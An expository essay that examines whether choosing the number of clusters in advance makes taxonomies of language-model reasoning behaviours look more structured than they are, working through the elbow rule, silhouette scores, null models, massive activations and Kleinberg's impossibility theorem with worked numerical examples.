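# Does fixing the number of clusters make language-model behaviour taxonomies look more structured than they are?

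## How behaviours are sorted into clusters, and how the number is chosen

Cluster analysis divides objects into groups whose members resemble one another more than they resemble the other objects. Medical researchers use it to look for subtypes of a disease. More recently, researchers have used it to study language models. They record what a model writes, or the numbers it computes as it writes, then sort the records into groups, name each group, and publish the names as a taxonomy of the model's behaviours. A taxonomy of reasoning might list verifying a result, backtracking and setting a subgoal.

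The number of groups is called k, and in the usual methods someone either sets it directly or uses a rule that picks it from a range. An algorithm set to find ten groups returns ten groups, and a language model can write a plausible name for each. The resulting list looks much the same whether the behaviour falls into ten distinct kinds or varies continuously and the algorithm divided it into ten. The same problem arises in medicine. Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2020), in *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, point to type-2 diabetes, where some researchers found four groups of patients and others found five.

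### From recordings to a named list

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) describe one such pipeline from start to finish in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They wanted a list of the reasoning steps in nine "thinking" models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They took 12,102 prompts from MMLU-Pro, a question set that covers many subjects, and split the models' reasoning into 430,122 sentences at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. At six layers of each model, they averaged the activations over each sentence. An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one token (a word or a piece of one).

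Researchers make several decisions before any clustering. They can divide the text into sentences, paragraphs or single tokens, and each choice gives a different set of points. Venhoff and colleagues chose sentences, assuming that one to three kinds of reasoning characterise each. The choice of prompts matters too. The team concedes that its taxonomies lean towards mathematics, often with a category just for numerical computation. Researchers who cluster a model's outputs also have to decide how to turn text into vectors, because the algorithm measures distances between vectors. Weighted word counts are a common choice, according to Schubert's *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (2022).

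Next, many pipelines rescale the numbers and reduce them to fewer dimensions. Rescaling partly determines which points count as close, because a distance adds up differences along every axis. Researchers reduce dimensions because clustering algorithms tend to do worse with many features, and an activation from even a small model can hold 1,536 numbers. When Dalmaijer and colleagues simulated data with known groups, the k-means algorithm recovered the groups about equally well with or without the reduction, but the silhouette, a popular score for how distinct the groups are, changed. Reduction can therefore alter the apparent evidence for clusters without altering the quality of the grouping. In Schubert's example, by contrast, a routine reduction to two dimensions destroyed all the signal that could have distinguished five sets of newsgroup posts.

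The most common tool for grouping the points is k-means, which places k centres among them and assigns each point to the nearest. Venhoff and colleagues instead used a small sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active units. Their SAE turns an activation x into a short list of unit strengths, sets all but the three largest to zero, and computes an approximation x̂ from those three. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Each unit then serves as a category, and the number of units, called the dictionary size, has the same role as k in k-means. SAEs elsewhere in the field have far larger dictionaries, but Venhoff and colleagues kept theirs between 5 and 50 so that the units would have to capture broad variation in reasoning rather than incidental linguistic detail. They write that the dictionary size encodes "the number of distinct reasoning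 mechanisms we expect a model to use", which makes the count a hypothesis.

To name a category, the team gave OpenAI's o4-mini model the 100 sentences that activated the unit most strongly and 100 random sentences from the same cluster. They told o4-mini that the sentences had a similar role in the reasoning and asked for a crisp title that captured a single concept, with no option to answer that the sentences had little in common. As a check, a human annotator labelled the 15 categories of one model without seeing o4-mini's titles. Eight labels matched exactly, six matched partly, and one did not match. For one category, the human wrote "Calculate physical properties" and o4-mini wrote "Applying Known Formulas". The first is a subject and the second a mental operation, so they would give readers of the taxonomy rather different ideas of what the model does. The matches show that the groups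 have recognisable content, but a person could probably label slices of a smooth spread just as successfully, because neighbouring points there also tend to resemble each other.

To choose the layer and the dictionary size, Venhoff and colleagues tried ten sizes, from 5 to 50 in steps of five, at each of the six layers, which made 60 candidate taxonomies per model. A cheaper language model, GPT-4.1-mini, graded each taxonomy on whether it could sort sentences using the category titles and descriptions (consistency), how well sentences fitted their assigned category (completeness), and how many pairs of categories differed in meaning (independence). The average of the three grades rose with dictionary size. The team identified an "elbow" at 10 to 20 categories across all the models, and chose sizes between 5 and 15 for individual models.

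The team first considered measuring independence by the angle between the directions that different units write to. These directions were almost parallel in every configuration (cosine similarity near 1.0), so the measure barely distinguished one taxonomy from another, and the team judged the meaning of the titles and descriptions instead. They also rescaled the grades within each model so that the worst configuration scored 0 and the best scored 1. This doesn't change how configurations rank within a model, but it hides how much the choice between them mattered, because raw grades between 0.70 and 0.74 would fill the same scale as grades between 0.2 and 0.9.

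### Inertia and the elbow

With k-means the choice of k takes a purer form, because there is a single quantity to minimise. For data points x and a set C of k centres, it is

inertia = Σₓ min over c in C of ‖x − c‖²

that is, the squared distance from each point to its nearest centre, summed over all points. The standard algorithm starts from some set of centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. Neither step can raise the inertia, so the procedure always stops, although it may stop at a solution that is only locally good. And it always stops with k clusters, which Schubert describes as "giving a (false) suggestion of success".

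Running the algorithm for many values of k and keeping the one with the lowest inertia cannot work, because the lowest achievable inertia falls with each added centre until every distinct point has its own and the inertia is zero. Schubert explains why in a footnote. Adding a centre to any solution, exactly on a point that does not already coincide with its own centre, reduces that point's contribution to zero and leaves no other point further from its nearest centre than before. The best solution with k + 1 centres therefore has lower inertia than the best with k, although a single run may find a poor solution and not show this. The argument assumes nothing about the data, so it holds for tight, distant clumps and for pure noise. Similarly, the lowest reachable error of an SAE never rises with dictionary size, because an extra unit can sit idle.

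For example, with six points on a line at 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, one centre at 5 gives an inertia of 25 + 16 + 9 + 9 + 16 + 25 = 100. Two centres, at 1 and 9, reduce it to 4. The lowest possible values after that are 2.5 for three centres, 1 for four, 0.5 for five and 0 for six. The minimum is at k = 6, which is useless because every point is its own cluster. When plotted, inertia drops steeply between one centre and two, then stays nearly flat. The elbow rule is to choose the k where the curve bends, which here is 2. The reasoning is that each new centre up to the right k separates real groups and reduces inertia a lot, while any further centre only splits a group that belonged together.

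Writers usually trace the rule to the psychologist Robert Thorndike's partly comic presidential address to the Psychometric Society, *Who Belongs in the Family?* (1953). Thorndike had ratings of 12 Air Force jobs on 19 attributes and wanted to sort the jobs into families. He used average distance within a family, rather than the squared distance that k-means uses. He had a workable method for a given k, but admitted "I am stumped" about how to choose k. He wanted a significance test for the drop in average distance from one k to the next. But he suspected that any such test would assume normally distributed data, with a smooth spread and a single peak, which is nearly the opposite of what someone looking for families expects.

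Thorndike instead offered the intuition that a "sudden marked flattening" of the curve should mark the right number of clusters. He tested this on three artificial data sets, each built around four centres with random scatter, and the curves gave it little support. So the elbow rule failed on synthetic data in the paper that people cite for it. His last suggestion was to fix k by "administrative fiat", so that an organisation that can only handle six appraisals per person would make six clusters.

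Schubert's main complaint is that the elbow depends partly on how the curve is drawn. The horizontal axis counts clusters and the vertical axis measures squared distance, so the angle between two stretches of the curve has no meaning of its own, and stretching an axis or changing the range of k can easily move the bend. If the plot for the six points starts at k = 2, as plots often do, the values are 4, 2.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. The first two drops are 1.5 each and the last two are 0.5 each, which puts the elbow at k = 4 even though the points clearly form two clumps.

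Venhoff and colleagues used the elbow in a curve of graded quality. Schubert's proof about inertia does not apply to this curve, because no theorem guarantees that the score rises with the number of categories. But the elbow still depends on the range plotted. Venhoff and colleagues tested numbers of categories starting at five and increasing in fives, so they could not have detected that a model had three kinds of reasoning step, or no distinct kinds.

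### The silhouette

The other popular rule has a better-defined target. Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, proposed it mainly as a picture for inspecting a finished clustering, since clustering methods "always come up with k groups, whatever the data are like". For each point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster. Work out its average distance to the members of every other cluster in turn, and let b be the smallest of those averages. The point's silhouette is

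s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A point's silhouette ranges from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that the point is much closer to its own cluster than to the next-nearest one. A value around 0 means that it lies between two clusters, and a negative value suggests that it is in the wrong one. A point alone in its cluster has no within-cluster distance a, so Rousseeuw set its silhouette to 0, a choice he called arbitrary.

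When the six points in the example are split into two clumps, the point at 0 is at distances 1 and 2 from the other points in its clump, so the average is a = 1.5. Its distances to the points in the other clump are 8, 9 and 10, so the average is b = 9, and s = (9 − 1.5) / 9 = 0.83. The scores for the other five points are calculated the same way.

| Point | a | b | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 9 | 0.83 |
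| 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 7 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 7 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 1 | 8 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 9 | 0.83 |

The average is 0.83 at k = 2. The chosen k is the candidate with the largest average. At k = 3 the algorithm has to break up a clump, say into {0} and {1, 2}. The point at 0, now alone in its cluster, scores 0 by convention. The point at 1 also scores 0, because it is as close to the point at 0 as to the point at 2, and the average over all six points falls to 0.49. It is 0.17 at k = 4, 0.08 at k = 5 and 0 at k = 6. Unlike inertia, the average silhouette can go up or down as k increases, because splitting a natural group lowers it. Merging two groups usually lowers it too, because merging increases the value of a. Multiplying all the distances by a constant leaves the average unchanged, which removes one of the elbow's problems.

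The silhouette is undefined for k = 1, however, because the definition of b needs a second cluster. Choosing the k with the largest average therefore can never lead to the conclusion that the data form a single group. The only warning is a low score, and somebody must decide what counts as low. Rousseeuw's own example was a survey in which political science students rated how different twelve countries were. The average was 0.28 for two clusters and 0.33 for three, the highest for any k up to twelve. He said that the two-cluster structure looked relatively weak. He also warned against trusting a high average. Seven identical points and one distant outlier score 0.88 at k = 2, even though the clustering has only separated the outlier from the rest.

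Many applied papers now quote the labels that Kaufman and Rousseeuw gave to ranges of the average silhouette width in their 1990 book *Finding Groups in Data*. An average above about 0.7 counts as strong structure, and one from 0.5 to 0.7 as reasonable. Between 0.25 and 0.5 the structure is weak and could be artificial, and below 0.25 there is no substantial structure. *Classifying development stages of primeval European beech forests* reports averages between 0.16 and 0.27 for plots in two reserves, sorted into two to five clusters, which mostly fall in the lowest range. *Evaluating performance of health care facilities at meeting HIV-indicator reporting requirements*, a study of Kenyan clinics, attributes a lowest cut-off of 0.2, rather than 0.25, to the same book.

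A discrepancy of 0.05 hardly matters in itself, but it is consistent with the cut-offs being conventions. They stay the same whatever the sample size, the number of dimensions or the value of k, and none of them is an error rate. Six evenly spaced points have an average silhouette score of 0.51 at k = 2, which counts as reasonable structure even though there is no gap between groups. Real groups that overlap can score below 0.5, as happened in an illustration by Dalmaijer and colleagues, even though k-means had sorted most of the points correctly.

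### Three claims a taxonomy can make

The textbook chapter *Cluster Analysis* opens by describing clusters as "meaningful, useful, or both". Much of the confusion about behaviour taxonomies seems to come from treating meaningful and useful as the same thing, and it helps to separate three claims that people can make with the same list of names.

The most modest claim is that the partition is a useful summary. Dress sizes are one of Thorndike's examples. A manufacturer has to decide how many sizes to make and where each begins and ends, and can choose well even if the population has no gaps between one size and the next. Setting k by administrative fiat is fine here. The claim would be undermined if, for instance, people could not apply the categories or another division predicted more. Much of what Venhoff and colleagues go on to do with their categories is nudge a model's reasoning with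 one vector per category, which arguably requires only that the categories be a useful summary.

Another possible claim is that the data are not random, which always means that they differ from some null model, a description of data without the structure in question. This claim is more informative when the null model is harder to rule out. Almost any real data will differ from points scattered evenly through a box. Activations whose coordinates rise and fall together, for example, form a stretched cloud, which differs from even scatter even if it contains no groups.

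The strongest claim is that the data fall into exactly k clusters separated by regions of low density. Thorndike had this in mind when he wrote that a distinctively best set of families exists only where specimens concentrate in certain regions. The claim has two parts, that the gaps exist and that there are exactly k clusters. Dalmaijer and colleagues describe the typical practice as first testing whether the data cluster reliably and then finding how many clusters fit best. A grid search that begins at five categories chooses a number without first testing whether the data cluster.

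A reader is likely to take a sentence such as "the model has fifteen reasoning mechanisms" to mean that the clusters are separated, whatever its author meant. Venhoff and colleagues describe clustering as a way of identifying "natural groupings", although an SAE that lets three categories be active in the same sentence is hard to reconcile with groups that have empty space between them. If separated clusters exist, the data differ from any null model that lacks them, but data can also differ from such a model without containing separated clusters. A taxonomy can be useful even if neither is true. How strongly an average silhouette of 0.5 supports the existence of separated clusters depends on what data with no clusters would have scored after the same processing.

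## What the mathematics says about data with no clusters

For a few simple distributions without clusters, we can calculate the scores by hand. The easiest case is points spread evenly along a line. No stretch of the line is emptier than any other, so any boundary between groups is arbitrary.

### An even line cut into slices

Suppose a large number of points fill the line from 0 to 1 evenly. Points spread evenly over a length L have variance L²/12, so the whole line has variance 1/12. The best k-means solution cuts the line into k equal slices and puts a centre in the middle of each. Each slice has length 1/k, so the average squared distance from a point to its nearest centre is 1/(12k²), which is 1/k² of the original variance. Two slices leave 25% of the variance, three leave 11% and four leave 6%.

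Schubert gets 1/k for the same case by adding the variances of the slices without weighting each by its share of the points. This makes 1/k a misleading baseline for real one-dimensional data, because even points spread evenly along a line beat it.

The inertia curve for the even line drops by 0.75 between one centre and two, by 0.14 between two and three, and by 0.05 between three and four. Most people would see an elbow at two, or perhaps three. *Clustering Redemption* (Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn, 2018) gives a formal version of the elbow rule, which defines the natural number of clusters as the k with the largest ratio between the lowest cost for k − 1 clusters and the lowest cost for k. If the cost is inertia, the ratio for an even line is (k/(k − 1))², which is 4 at k = 2, 2.25 at k = 3 and 1.78 at k = 4. The formal rule therefore finds two clusters in any evenly filled line,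 although the line has none.

The curve 1/k² also has the same shape at every scale. If someone tries only 5, 10, 15 and 20 clusters, the inertia relative to the first value is again 1, 0.25, 0.11 and 0.06, and the bend moves from 2 to 10. Venhoff and colleagues saw their elbow at 10 to 20 categories on such a grid. Their curve did not show inertia, but a smooth curve of diminishing returns can easily have a bend near the start of the plotted range. An elbow at the second or third value on a grid is therefore weak evidence for that number of clusters.

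### The silhouette of half a line

The silhouette does not fall automatically as k grows, so it might seem a better guard against arbitrary cuts. Cut the same line at 0.5 and take a point x in the left half. Its average distance to the other points in the left half is

a = 2x² − x + 0.25

and its average distance to the points in the right half is

b = 0.75 − x

because the middle of the right half is at 0.75. Since a is never larger than b here, the silhouette is

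s = (b − a) / b = (0.5 − 2x²) / (0.75 − x)

The silhouette value is 0.67 at the far end of the line, rises to 0.76 near x = 0.19, and falls to 0 at the cut. Its average over the left half is 2 − 1.25 × ln 3, or about 0.63, and the right half has the same average by symmetry. So a line with no groups in it scores about 0.63, well inside Kaufman and Rousseeuw's "reasonable structure" band.

The score is high because the silhouette compares average distances and does not measure whether the space at the boundary is empty. Only points close to the cut, about a fifth of those on the line, score below 0.5.

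Adding more slices lowers the average only a little. The two end slices still average 0.63 because each has a neighbour on only one side, while the slices between them, with neighbours on both sides, average 0.52. The overall average is therefore 0.52 + 0.22/k, which never drops below 0.5, so every choice of k counts as reasonable structure.

| k | Share of variance left | Average silhouette |
|---|---|---|
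| 1 | 1 | undefined |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.54 |

### One normal distribution cut at its mean

Data spread evenly along a line segment stops abruptly at both ends, which real data seldom does. A normal distribution is a more realistic model of a single group because it has one peak and thins out on both sides. Splitting it at the mean puts the boundary where the points are densest, even though separate clusters should have few points between them.

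Cutting a normal distribution at its mean gives two halves whose averages lie √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations above and below the mean. Total variance is the variance within the halves plus the variance between their averages. The variance between the averages is 2/π, or about 64% of the total, which leaves 36% within the halves. The average silhouette, calculated numerically, is about 0.55, which is again "reasonable".

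Activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, however, and dimension changes the result a great deal. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, worked out the general case for a test that asks whether a two-way split is tighter than one normal cloud would give. Any normal cloud has a set of perpendicular axes along which its coordinates vary independently. Call the variances along them λ₁, λ₂ and so on, with λ₁ the largest. The best cut is at right angles to the longest axis, and it leaves

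1 − (2/π) × λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … )

of the total variance. The number of dimensions matters only through the share that the longest axis holds.

If a cloud has equal spread in d dimensions, each axis holds 1/d of the variance, and cutting the cloud in half across one axis removes 2/(πd) of the total. This is 32% in two dimensions but only about 3% in twenty. The silhouette falls too, to roughly 0.03 in twenty dimensions, because the two halves differ along only one of the twenty axes. Rousseeuw described the limiting case, in which every pair of points is equally far apart and every silhouette is 0 for any k. He advised looking for an alternative to clustering when even the highest average silhouette is rather small.

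The elbow also fades as dimensions are added. When data are spread evenly along a line, two centres remove three quarters of the variance. Doing the same in a twenty-dimensional cube by halving every axis would take 2²⁰ centres, or about a million. Schubert cites a more general rate from the statisticians Krzanowski and Lai, who expect inertia to fall in proportion to k^(−2/d), where k is the number of clusters and d the number of dimensions. For large d, this curve is nearly flat. A silhouette of 0.6 in a round cloud with many dimensions would therefore be good evidence of groups.

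That protection depends on the cloud being round, with equal variance in every direction. If one axis holds half of the variance, the best split into two clusters removes 32% of the total variance, however many other dimensions there are. The average silhouette is then about 0.25 when the remaining variance is spread thinly over many axes. Reducing the data to one or two dimensions before clustering also raises the silhouette, because it discards the axes that were keeping it low.

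Small samples can also make a round cloud look stretched. Huang and colleagues use results from random-matrix theory on how far the largest measured variance exceeds the true one. With 50 points in 1,000 dimensions and a true variance of 1 along every axis, the largest measured variance is about 30, so the longest axis seems to hold 3% of the total variance instead of 0.1%. With 48,000 points in 1,536 dimensions, the same calculation gives about 1.4, so this mainly affects small studies.

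The normal distribution is only one definition of "no clusters". Huang and colleagues define a single cluster as a sample from one normal distribution, and note that evenly spread data may not meet that definition. Ruling out a normal distribution therefore does not establish that the data has separate groups. Some researchers also run surrogate data through the same pipeline, designed to match the shape of the real data more closely than a normal distribution does.

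### How stretched real activations are

Activations are often far from round. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports measurements of 65,705 activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on 88 articles. The longest axis accounted for 5% of the variance in the initial embeddings, 21% after layer 1, 59% after layer 2 and 92% to 93% in layers 3 to 6. The share dropped to between 45% and 78% in the last layers, and to 6% after the final normalisation, which rescales each activation just before the model predicts the next token. In untrained copies of the network, the share was 4% to 5% at every layer, so the stretching comes from training.

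If these clouds were normal, the formula from Huang and colleagues would give the following results for the best two-way cut.

| Cloud | Share of variance on longest axis | Share the cut removes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal spread in 20 dimensions | 5% | 3% |
| One axis holds half | 50% | 32% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93% | 59% |
| Pythia-160M, after final normalisation | 6% | 4% |

Two researchers studying the same model on the same text could therefore get very different evidence for clusters if one took activations from layer 4 and the other took them after the final normalisation.

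Other models may be less extreme. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much of the variance single coordinates held in several models, using 2,048 tokens from 100 prompts. The largest coordinate held about 9% on average, ranging from 1% to 17%, and the top five together held about 19%. The paper calls this concentration moderate. But the longest axis can run diagonally across many coordinates, so the largest coordinate's share is only a lower limit on the axis's share. If the longest axis held only 9%, the cloud would be far rounder than the middle of Pythia-160M, and the best cut would remove about 6% of its variance.

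Massive activations are a common cause of the unevenness. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) describes them as a small set of values tens of thousands of times larger than the rest. They tend to occur in fixed coordinates and on particular tokens, often the first one in the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, once a massive activation had appeared on a token, that token's activation vector kept almost the same direction and size across later layers and across inputs from different tasks.

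The start tokens of unrelated texts end up close together and far from everything else, so they form a separated cluster, unlike the two halves of a smooth cloud. Suppose that one token per article was responsible for the 93% in the Pythia-160M data. The distance from those 88 points to the rest would have to be about 100 times the typical spread of the rest, which is well within the range for massive activations. Clustering with k = 2 would then split the 88 points from more than 65,000 others, and the average silhouette would be about 0.99. Rousseeuw's warning about a lone outlier applies with more force here, because an outlier alone in its cluster scores 0, while these points would each score close to 1. The cluster would be real, but it would reflect only the tokens' position in the text, not what the model was doing.

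Averaging over a sentence reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If one token in a 25-token sentence has a value 100,000 times the usual size, the average for that coordinate is still about 4,000 times the usual size. The first sentences of responses or prompts might then form their own group, and a language model asked to name it would probably call it something like "Introducing the problem".

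Treating these large values as noise would be a mistake. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that when models of 160 and 290 million parameters had a separate, protected channel for their answers, the massive activations reappeared inside it. The paper presents this as evidence that they have a function. *Embracing Anisotropy* argues that some high-magnitude coordinates distinguish subject areas and can be used to steer a model. If so, clusters along those coordinates might separate chemistry questions from law questions, which is a meaningful difference but not one in kinds of reasoning.

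Variance is a poor guide to which directions affect what a model does. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) reports an experiment that pushed activations by equal amounts in different directions and measured the change in the model's predictions. A large fraction of directions had almost no effect, and the effective number of directions that mattered was far below the full dimension. A direction with a clear interpretation can also hold very little variance. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), a direction learned from scores for states of mind held between 1.6% and 4.8% of the variance in five sets of text representations, which was more than any of 500 random directions held.

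K-means could miss a real division if an unrelated direction has enough variance. Suppose a direction with 4.8% of the variance separated two behaviours perfectly, with every point at one of two values. Splitting the data there would remove at most 4.8% of the variance. Cutting an unrelated, smoothly varying direction with 9% of the variance in half would remove 5.7%, so k-means with k = 2 would make the arbitrary cut instead of the real one. This happens whenever the smooth direction has more than about 1.6 times the variance of the direction that separates the behaviours. The percentages come from different models and are only illustrative, but a ratio of 1.6 is small compared with the unevenness in Pythia-160M.

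Rescaling every coordinate to equal variance would reduce the influence of the coordinates that vary most. It would also inflate coordinates that hardly vary, and it would not remove correlations between coordinates, so the cloud of data points could still be stretched along a diagonal.

### No score for a single cluster

The silhouette is undefined at k = 1, so picking the k with the highest average silhouette can never give the answer "no clusters". For the even line, it gives two. The procedure therefore cannot test whether clusters exist. Requiring a minimum score would not fix this, because the even line scores higher than the real but overlapping groups in the illustration by Dalmaijer and colleagues.

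Sträng and Dinh (2025), in *An upper bound of the silhouette validation metric for clustering*, calculate a ceiling on the average silhouette from the distances between points alone. For each point, they treat its nearest points as its cluster and all the others as the neighbouring cluster, choose the cluster size that gives the highest silhouette, and then average these silhouettes over all the points. The ceiling is often well below 1, so an average of 0.4 might be close to the best that any partition of the data could achieve. The ceiling helps to interpret low scores like this, but not misleadingly high ones. On a densely filled line, every point has another point almost on top of it, so the ceiling is close to 1 even though there are no clusters.

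Inertia, unlike the silhouette, is defined at k = 1. Schubert argues that a method for choosing k should be able to pick 1 when the data contain no meaningful clusters, and comparing inertia with what unclustered data would produce makes that possible. Cohen-Addad and colleagues use a ratio rule that explicitly excludes k = 1 because they consider a single cluster trivial. That is reasonable when the data are already known to have groups, but in a study of model behaviour, whether groups exist is the main question.

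### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

All these examples concern particular rules, and a better rule might exist. The computer scientist Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved a limit on what any rule can do. The theorem covers every method that takes the distances between points and returns one partition, with the number of clusters left open. Kleinberg considered three properties that such a method might be expected to have:

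- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same positive number, as in a change from metres to feet, does not change the partition.
- Richness: for every possible partition of the points, some set of distances leads the method to return it.
- Consistency: if points in the same cluster move closer together, and points in different clusters move further apart, the partition stays the same.

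No method has all three properties. By richness, the method puts every point in its own cluster for some set of distances, A, and all the points in one cluster for another set, B. If we multiply every distance in B by a number so large that each exceeds the corresponding distance in A, scale invariance requires the method to still return one cluster. But the enlarged distances can also be reached from A by moving separate clusters further apart, so consistency requires the method to put every point in its own cluster, which is a contradiction.

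Any two of the properties are compatible. Single linkage starts with every point in its own group and repeatedly joins the two groups whose closest members are nearest. If it stops at a fixed distance, it loses scale invariance. If it stops at a fixed fraction of the largest distance in the data, it loses consistency. If it stops when k groups remain, it keeps both of those properties but loses richness, because it can only return partitions into k groups. *A Uniqueness Theorem for Clustering* (2012) builds on this last option by requiring richness only among partitions with a fixed number of clusters. Fixing k is therefore a legitimate way to avoid the theorem, but anyone who does so has assumed the number of groups and cannot report it as a finding.

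Critics attack consistency more often than the other properties. In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ackerman and Ben-David give an example in which six clusters move into three tight groups. Consistency permits all of these changes, yet afterwards three clusters describe the data better than six. Ackerman and Ben-David propose setting requirements for scores rather than for methods. Under their version of consistency, such changes must not lower the original partition's score, but another partition's score may rise by more. The three requirements then no longer conflict, which they prove by constructing scores that meet all three.

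Inertia fails one of these requirements, richness, because it nearly always improves when a cluster is split. Ackerman and Ben-David conclude that the number of clusters has to be fixed before such a measure can be used to judge a partition. According to *Medoid Silhouette clustering with automatic cluster number selection* (2023), the statisticians Batool and Hennig proved that the average silhouette satisfies all the requirements. But it also gives an evenly filled line a score of 0.63. This is possible because Ackerman and Ben-David require richness only for non-trivial partitions, which exclude the partition with a single cluster, so a score can meet every requirement without being able to indicate that the data has no groups.

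Cohen-Addad and colleagues instead study clustering methods, and require consistency only when the natural number of clusters stays the same. Single linkage then has all three properties. Their guarantee for k-means requires every point to be more than 5.3 times as far from any other centre as from its own, and no cluster to be more than one and a half times the size of another. Two tight clumps such as {0, 1, 2} and {8, 9, 10} meet these conditions, since every point is at least 7 times as far from the other centre as from its own. An even line cut in half does not, because the points at the cut are equally far from both centres. The k-means guarantee therefore applies to data for which k was already easy to choose.

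In a recent reply, *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) drop the requirement that a method return a single partition. They consider methods that return nested clusters, in which large groups contain smaller ones. If a group tightens into two subgroups, such a method can keep the group and add the subgroups. They show that infinitely many of these methods satisfy the hierarchical versions of Kleinberg's properties. The methods' results can differ greatly, but all of them include any clusters that are sufficiently well separated.

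Kleinberg's theorem leaves open whether a dataset has a true number of clusters, though people sometimes take it to rule one out. If a model's activations fell into four dense clumps with wide gaps between them, the clumps would exist whether or not any method had all three properties, and the result from Kuroda and colleagues suggests that many sensible methods would find them. The theorem holds for all data, clustered or not, so it is not evidence that a particular taxonomy is arbitrary.

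A researcher cannot determine the number of clusters, k, from distances alone, but also has to decide what counts as a cluster and at what level of detail. If the data form two widely spaced families, each made up of three tight subgroups, both 2 and 6 are defensible values of k. Even whether data have any cluster structure depends on a definition. *A Theoretical Study of Clusterability and Clustering Quality* compares several reasonable-looking definitions from the literature and shows that any two of them can conflict.

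## Simulations in which the true number of clusters is known

When researchers simulate data, they decide how many groups to generate, so they can check whether a rule recovers that number. Schubert tried 21 criteria for choosing k on five small data sets. One has three well-separated groups, one has three overlapping groups, and one has 25 blobs, some of which touch. The other two, evenly spread noise and a single normal distribution, contain no groups. Schubert applied each criterion once over a narrow range of k (up to 10, or 50 for the blobs) and once over a wide range (up to 25, or 100 for the blobs).

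The table gives both answers for seven of the criteria. The Kneedle and AutoElbow algorithms look for the elbow automatically. The variance ratio compares the variance between cluster centres with the variance inside clusters, adjusting for k. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) improves with a closer fit and worsens with each extra centre. The gap statistic compares the data's inertia with that of random data.

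| Criterion | Three separate groups | Three overlapping groups | 25 blobs | Even spread | One normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneedle | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 8, 10 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 |
| AutoElbow | 3, 3 | 3, 6 | 9, 11 | 4, 6 | 4, 7 |
| Silhouette | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 21, 21 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Variance ratio | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 25, 25 | 9, 20 | 4, 4 |
| BIC, original | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 25, 100 | 9, 25 | 1, 1 |
| BIC, corrected | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 25, 25 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
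| Gap statistic | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | unstable | unstable | 1, 1 |

On the three separate groups, 20 of the 21 criteria selected the correct number of clusters, so success on clear groups is weak evidence that a criterion is good. The criteria differ much more on data without groups. The silhouette selected 4 for the even spread, presumably because an evenly filled square divides neatly into quarters, and 3 for the single normal distribution. Both were bound to be wrong, because the correct number is 1 and the silhouette cannot select it. But for each dataset it selected the same number under both ranges of k, and a researcher could easily mistake that consistency for evidence that the clusters are real.

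The silhouette also gave 21 clusters for the 25 blobs, because it grouped touching blobs together. This is an error only if the aim is to recover the number of blobs Schubert generated. For someone who wants clusters separated by empty space, 21 may be the better answer.

The variance ratio gave the correct number of clusters for the 25 blobs, but on the even spread the number it gave rose from 9 to 20 when the range of cluster counts tested was widened. Schubert notes that a careful reader would see from a plot of the scores that this result is poor. The gap statistic correctly gave one cluster for the single normal distribution but not for the even spread, and on the harder data sets its result changed with the random seed.

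Only the corrected BIC matched the generated number on all five sets. The original version, from a program called X-means, appears to contain a mistake in its formula. But even the corrected version assumes that clusters are round and equally wide, which describes many activations poorly. For example, cutting a single normal cloud in 20 dimensions, with half of its variance along one axis, into two removes 32% of the variance. Under the formula for round clusters, that raises the log-likelihood by about 3.8 per point, while recording which half each point belongs to lowers it by only about 0.7. The penalty for the extra centre is negligible in a large sample, so the corrected BIC would split this cloud too.

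Schubert used one example of each kind of data, so the experiment shows which mistakes are possible but not how often they happen.

### Why a wider range moves the elbow

Most of the elbow detectors changed their answer on the same data when the range of k grew. Kneedle, for example, smooths the inertia curve, rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1, and finds the point where the curve is furthest from the diagonal. The rescaling uses the ends of the plotted range, so adding larger values of k changes the shape of the whole curve and can move that point.

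For a simple curve we can work out the size of the effect. Suppose that inertia falls in proportion to 1/k, which is the rate that Krzanowski and Lai expect in two dimensions, and that the plot runs from a clusters to K clusters. The point furthest below the diagonal is the one that minimises

(k − a) / (K − a) + (1/k − 1/K) / (1/a − 1/K)

and the minimum is at k = √(aK). The "elbow" is therefore set entirely by the ends of the range. A plot from 1 to 10 has its elbow at about 3, a plot from 1 to 25 at 5, and a plot from 1 to 100 at 10.

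Kneedle's results were close to the formula's. It returned 4 and 5 for the even spread. For the 25 blobs, it returned 8 when the limit was 50 and 10 when the limit was 100, compared with 7 and 10 from the formula. So its results depended on the range of the plot and hardly on the blobs.

Venhoff and colleagues plotted a range of 5 to 50, for which the formula gives √250, or about 16. This is within their elbow of 10 to 20 categories, but their curve may not follow 1/k, so the match could be a coincidence.

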